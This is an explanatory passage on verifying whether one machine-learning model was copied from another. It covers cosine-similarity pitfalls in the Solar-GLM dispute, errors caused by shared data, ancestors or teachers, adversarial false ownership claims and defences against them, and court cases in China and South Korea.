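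Sionic AI later re-examined its claim in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. This time the comparison also included Phi, an independent Microsoft model, and INTELLECT-3, which its developers had openly fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air.

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Correlation after subtracting averages |
|--|--|--|
| Solar and GLM | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Phi and GLM | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and Solar | 0.99 | 0.02 |
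| INTELLECT-3 and GLM | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Phi's cosine similarity to GLM was higher than Solar's. LayerNorm weights are mostly positive, so any two lists of them point in roughly the same direction. For example, (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but their correlation is −1 because one rises where the other falls. The new analysis removed the basis for the accusation but did not prove that Solar was independent, since LayerNorm weights make up less than 0.0002% of a model of this size. Cosine similarity can mislead a verifier in the same way when the embeddings being compared are mostly positive numbers.

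Thresholds also vary between datasets. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, calculated them for Lukas and colleagues' fingerprint, which uses adversarial examples meant to mislead only surrogates. On CIFAR-10, the highest match rate for an independent model was 28% and the lowest for a copy was 87%, so a threshold halfway between them would be 57.5%. On ten categories from ImageNet, the rates were 14% and 46%, so the halfway threshold would be 30%. The CIFAR-10 threshold would clear a suspect that matched on 40% of the queries, while the ImageNet threshold would flag it.

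Results from a fingerprint's inventors may not carry over to other models. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on classifiers of flowers and dog breeds. IPGuard wrongly flagged 30.6% of the independent models as copies, and SAC flagged 39.6%, though both had separated copies from independent models well in their inventors' tests. A third of these independent models came from another classifier trained on the victim's dataset, which may explain many of the errors.

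Shao and colleagues' own method flagged no independent models in 144 comparisons, but this is weaker evidence than 144 unrelated comparisons would be, because they involve only six different pairs of original classifiers. The researchers trained four originals and made 12 altered versions of each. For each original, they counted the 36 altered versions of the other three as independent, which gives 4 × 36 = 144 comparisons.

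### Shared data, ancestors and teachers

Two models can share an origin without either descending from the other, and a model can descend from another with permission. In such cases, what the verifier can conclude from a match depends on which other models they have compared.

| Situation | What a match may show | What else to check |
|--|--|--|
| Both models trained on the same data | They learned similar things from the same examples | Other models trained on that data |
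| Both models started from the same open model | They share an ancestor | The ancestor and its other descendants |
| The owner permitted distillation | The suspect descends from the victim | The licence or contract |
| Both models learned from a third model's answers | They share a teacher | The teacher and its other students |

If two models match because they were trained on the same data, the match is an error when the owner claims the model was copied, but not when the owner claims the data was used. The main test for claims about data is dataset inference, which Waheed and colleagues describe as looking for a decision boundary unusually far from the owner's examples. But *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022) found that it also flags models trained on different data from the same distribution. For example, a classifier trained on other photographs of cats can presumably have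 a boundary just as far from the owner's cat photographs.

When Liu and colleagues tested dataset inference on CIFAR-10, one independent model scored 90% on their scale, while the lowest-scoring copy scored 73%. No threshold could therefore separate copies from independent models. The method is better suited to data unlike anyone else's, such as the MiniCPM team's unpublished scans of bamboo characters.

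A shared ancestor is probably the most common difficulty with language models, since many developers fine-tune the same few open models. Suppose the victim and its ancestor give the same answers to 88 of 100 queries. A sibling that kept all the ancestor's answers would match the victim on those 88 without copying anything from it. Only the other 12 queries can show whether the suspect took something the victim learned in its own training. A match on 11 of them would be strong evidence of copying, while a match on one would be weak evidence, even if the suspect matched the victim on 89 queries overall.

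Most similarity scores also can't show which model came first. CKA, for example, gives the same value whichever model is the original. Even when the suspect does descend from the victim, a fingerprint can't show whether its operator stole the model. Humain derived its model openly, and a company might fine-tune a leaked model in good faith because someone else uploaded it under a false name.

A shared teacher can cause a false match even if the two models have no weights in common. If both learned from the same chatbot's answers, they may have inherited its mistakes and style. The verifier should therefore compare the suspect with the teacher too. If the suspect is closer to the teacher than to the victim, the teacher is the simpler explanation for the match. This check is impossible if the verifier doesn't know about the teacher, or if the teacher was a closed service's model that has since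 been withdrawn.

### Accusers who choose their own queries

The errors described so far can happen to an honest owner, but Liu and colleagues studied a dishonest one who wants to claim other people's models. The accuser must register the fingerprint before the rival model exists, so it can't be tailored to that model. The attack works as follows:

1. The accuser trains a model on data similar to what a rival would use, and several other models independent of it.
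2. The accuser alters ordinary images until these models misclassify them.
3. The accuser registers the images, the wrong labels and the first model with a timestamp.
4. When a rival releases a model, the accuser presents the images as a fingerprint. Adversarial examples that mislead several models often mislead others, so the rival's model tends to make the same mistakes.

An honest owner using Lukas and colleagues' method would discard these images, because they mislead independent models. A verifier who receives only the finished fingerprint can't tell that the accuser skipped this step. The table shows how often independent models matched such a fingerprint, even though their architecture and training data differed from the accuser's. The strict threshold is the lowest match rate of any real copy.

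| Innocent model | Match rate | Midpoint threshold | Strict threshold |
|--|--|--|--|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 94.3% | 57.5% | 87% |
| ImageNet classifier (ten categories) | 72.6% | 30% | 46% |
| Amazon Rekognition (faces) | 68.4% | 28.5% | 36% |

The claim succeeded in every row, even at the strict threshold. Making 100 images took less than 20 minutes, not counting model training. The accuser didn't need a good model, either. On CIFAR-10, a model with 75% accuracy was enough to claim one with 86.3% accuracy at the midpoint threshold.

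Liu and colleagues tested six schemes: Lukas and colleagues' fingerprint, dataset inference and four watermarks, including the trigger watermark of Adi and colleagues. False claims succeeded against all six at the midpoint threshold and against five at the strict threshold on every dataset. The sixth, a watermark whose triggers closely resemble ordinary images, resisted false claims at the strict threshold on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet because that threshold was 100%. Liu and colleagues argue that ten other schemes, including IPGuard, have the same weakness, but did not test them. The watermark results also show that a calculated chance of accidental matches means little if the accuser can choose the triggers and labels to suit each other.

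Other fingerprints compare entire outputs. Shao and colleagues attacked these by altering each image to make the accuser's model more confident of the correct label. Other good classifiers then tend to be confident of it too, so their outputs look alike. For ModelDiff on dog breeds, the attack reduced the average distance between the accuser's model and independent models from 0.131 to 0.093, below the average of 0.108 for real copies. It was less successful against ZestOfLIME, where the distance fell from 0.177 to 0.114, still above the average of 0.095 for copies.

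### Defences against false claims

Shao and colleagues guard against false accusations by making the accuser commit to a pattern in advance. The owner registers a 256-bit target, such as a small black-and-white logo, and alters 256 images so that the outputs of the owner's model encode the target. In one version, a bit is +1 if the cosine similarity between the model's outputs for an altered image and its original is at least 0.92, and −1 otherwise. A suspect model counts as a copy if at most 80 of its 256 bits differ from the target.

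If an independent model's bits were like coin tosses, the chance of so few errors would be at most one in a billion. The method also detected all 48 copies and altered versions in the tests, and independent models still failed to match when the researchers optimised the images to make false claims easier. But the researchers acknowledge that they can't prove resistance to false claims, and the bits are not like coin tosses. When models returned only their top label, independent models got 36.9% of the bits wrong on average, which is closer to the 31.6% threshold for a match than to the 50% expected by chance.

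An accuser could also cheat by choosing the target pattern. An unaltered image gives a similarity of 1 for every model, so its bit is always +1. If at least 176 of the target's 256 bits were +1, an accuser could leave all the images unaltered and claim any model. Whoever registers the patterns would have to reject such targets or, better, choose the bits at random.

A neutral verifier could also check the accuser's queries. Liu and colleagues suggest that the verifier train several independent models and reject a fingerprint that flags all of them. An accuser who learned enough about these models could design queries that avoid flagging them, so the verifier would have to limit the number of claims or charge for each one. The verifier could instead generate the queries itself. For most fingerprints, it would need to do this only when a dispute arises, but it would need access to the victim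 model. This wouldn't prevent false accusations based on dataset inference, because a dishonest owner can manipulate the training data beforehand.

A developer who has copied nothing can reduce the risk of a false accusation through adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the match rate from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it also lowered accuracy by 3.2 points and made training take 3 to 30 times as long. It seems unfair to impose this burden on them.

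Most of these defences depend on registration. Without timestamps, an accuser can wait for a rival model, query it and make adversarial examples that mislead only that model. The verifier's independent models would classify these images correctly, so the false claim would pass the check. Waheed and colleagues prevent this by requiring the victim to have the earlier timestamp, but their rule does not prevent false claims based on queries that already work on most models.

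Liu and colleagues knew of no model with such a registration timestamp. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that no institution has yet taken on the task of registering models, and suggest that intellectual property offices or AI regulators could do it. Even with a registry, a timestamp would show only when someone registered a model, not whether they had built it themselves.

### What courts and officials have considered

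On 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, in a copying dispute with the company Yiruike. Both had apps that turned photographs of people into animated characters. The court compared the models' architecture and the data of their convolutional layers rather than their outputs. It found both highly similar, and Yiruike offered no evidence of substantial differences, according to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025).

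The court held that Yiruike had competed unfairly, but it did not protect the model under copyright law. China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025) describes the judgment as the first in China to treat a model's structure and parameters as protected competitive interests.

Senior South Korean officials praised the technical debate that settled the Solar dispute within days, but they did not rule on the evidence. There seems to be no reported court decision on a fingerprint based on a model's outputs, though a limited search could easily miss one. If a court treated a match between such fingerprints as the Beijing court treated similar weights, an innocent developer might have to explain the match. Dated training records and intermediate versions of the model would probably be the developer's best evidence.
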